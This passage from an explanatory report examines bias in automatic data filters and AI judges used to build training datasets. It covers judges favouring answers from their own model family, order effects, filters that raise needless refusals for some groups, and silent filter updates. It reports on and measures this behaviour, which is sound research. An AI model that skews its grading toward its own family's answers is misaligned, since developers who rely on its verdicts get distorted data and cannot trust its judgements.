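With Mistral-7B as the student, the average score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. The score detects only differences between two judges, so the near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama could mean either that both are fair or that both have the same unjustified preference.

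The bias was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the answers. The score was 8.9 percent when the two came from the same series, and 2.8 percent with an older series from the same company. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's answers also produced a higher score (23.6 percent) than DPO on pairs that the model had only labelled (5.2 percent). A developer who uses one AI model to write, label and judge answers should therefore be most concerned about the answers it writes.

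The judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance. But a small classifier correctly identified, 82.4 percent of the time, which of the three students had written an answer, so the students had kept traces of their teachers' style. In a later experiment with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove that style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

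Newer judges still favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked the same answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Because the comparison uses the same answers, a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes good ones. The preference appeared with and without a scoring guide, and telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly.

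Tests of whether judges favour their own model family need to control for answer quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four older families of open-weight models, none of which graded its own output. Because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, a simple comparison of how each judge treated different families made the Qwen judge look strongly biased, at 16 points, and the Yi judge unbiased. However, the Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0 percent support while the other judges gave them 54.4 percent, and the Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7 percent while the others gave them 42.1 percent. Both judges therefore gave their own family 7.6 points of extra support. This extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, and allowing for human judgements of quality did not reduce it.

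Familiar wording seems to be part of the cause. Judges assigned each token in answers from their own model family about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the measured effect shrank by 61 percent.

AI judges may show less favouritism when they grade safety. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, compared the failure rates that several leading models gave to their own and other families and found no strong sign of favouritism, though this check could have missed a modest effect. Li, Sun and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, so a judge that applies a clear rule about harm might well be fairer than one that ranks general quality.

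How much this favouritism distorts a dataset depends on which models wrote the candidate answers. In UltraFeedback, several models wrote them, so a judge related to one of those models could favour its answers. The LLM-jp-4 developers sampled all four candidates from a single model, so the judge could not favour one model family over another, although it could still choose the answer closest to its own style.

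### From a biased filter to a biased model

Apart from the experiments with GPT-2 and with the students of larger models, these audits trained no language model on the data that the audited system would keep. Their results can't be used to predict how such a model would behave, and sometimes not even the direction of the effect. For example, needless refusals fell for almost all the groups when Chehbouni and colleagues removed the pairs with identity terms, so a filter that removes too many mentions of Muslims might not harm Muslim users.

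The damage also depends on the model's pretraining data. A model pretrained on plenty of African American English might lose little if fine-tuning contains less of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that the dialect makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in major pretraining datasets, so pretraining may not make up for the loss. Because a filter can leave average scores unchanged while one group gets more refusals, researchers would need to ask the same harmless questions in each dialect, both to a model trained on the filtered data and to the usual control trained on randomly selected data.

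### The case for automatic filters

These audits were possible because anyone can give a classifier two versions of a sentence and compare the scores. Testing labellers the same way is slow, and they may guess the purpose and adjust their answers. A fixed classifier also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a labeller may be stricter at the end of a shift.

In tests by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4 percent of AI judges' verdicts reversed when the order of the two answers was swapped, which would be a poor result for a human labeller. Developers can run each comparison in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie, but they then lose whatever information those pairs contained.

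The strongest argument for automatic filters is that a developer can correct one once and apply the correction to every example. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this on human-labelled pairs. GPT-4's mistakes favoured models trained on its outputs by 17.8 points. An adjustment based on a separate set of examples reduced this to 7.3 points, while changing the instructions did not help. The correction needed outside information, as did the human-guided labelling at Skywork.

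A change made centrally can also spread an error or alter results without anyone noticing. According to Hartmann and colleagues, when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to nontoxic and 232 changed from nontoxic to toxic. The ranking of 37 language models on a related benchmark also changed. Jigsaw had updated the model without giving users a way to keep the old version. A developer who records which version of a filter made each decision can at least rerun the old and new versions on the same examples and see which groups gained or lost.
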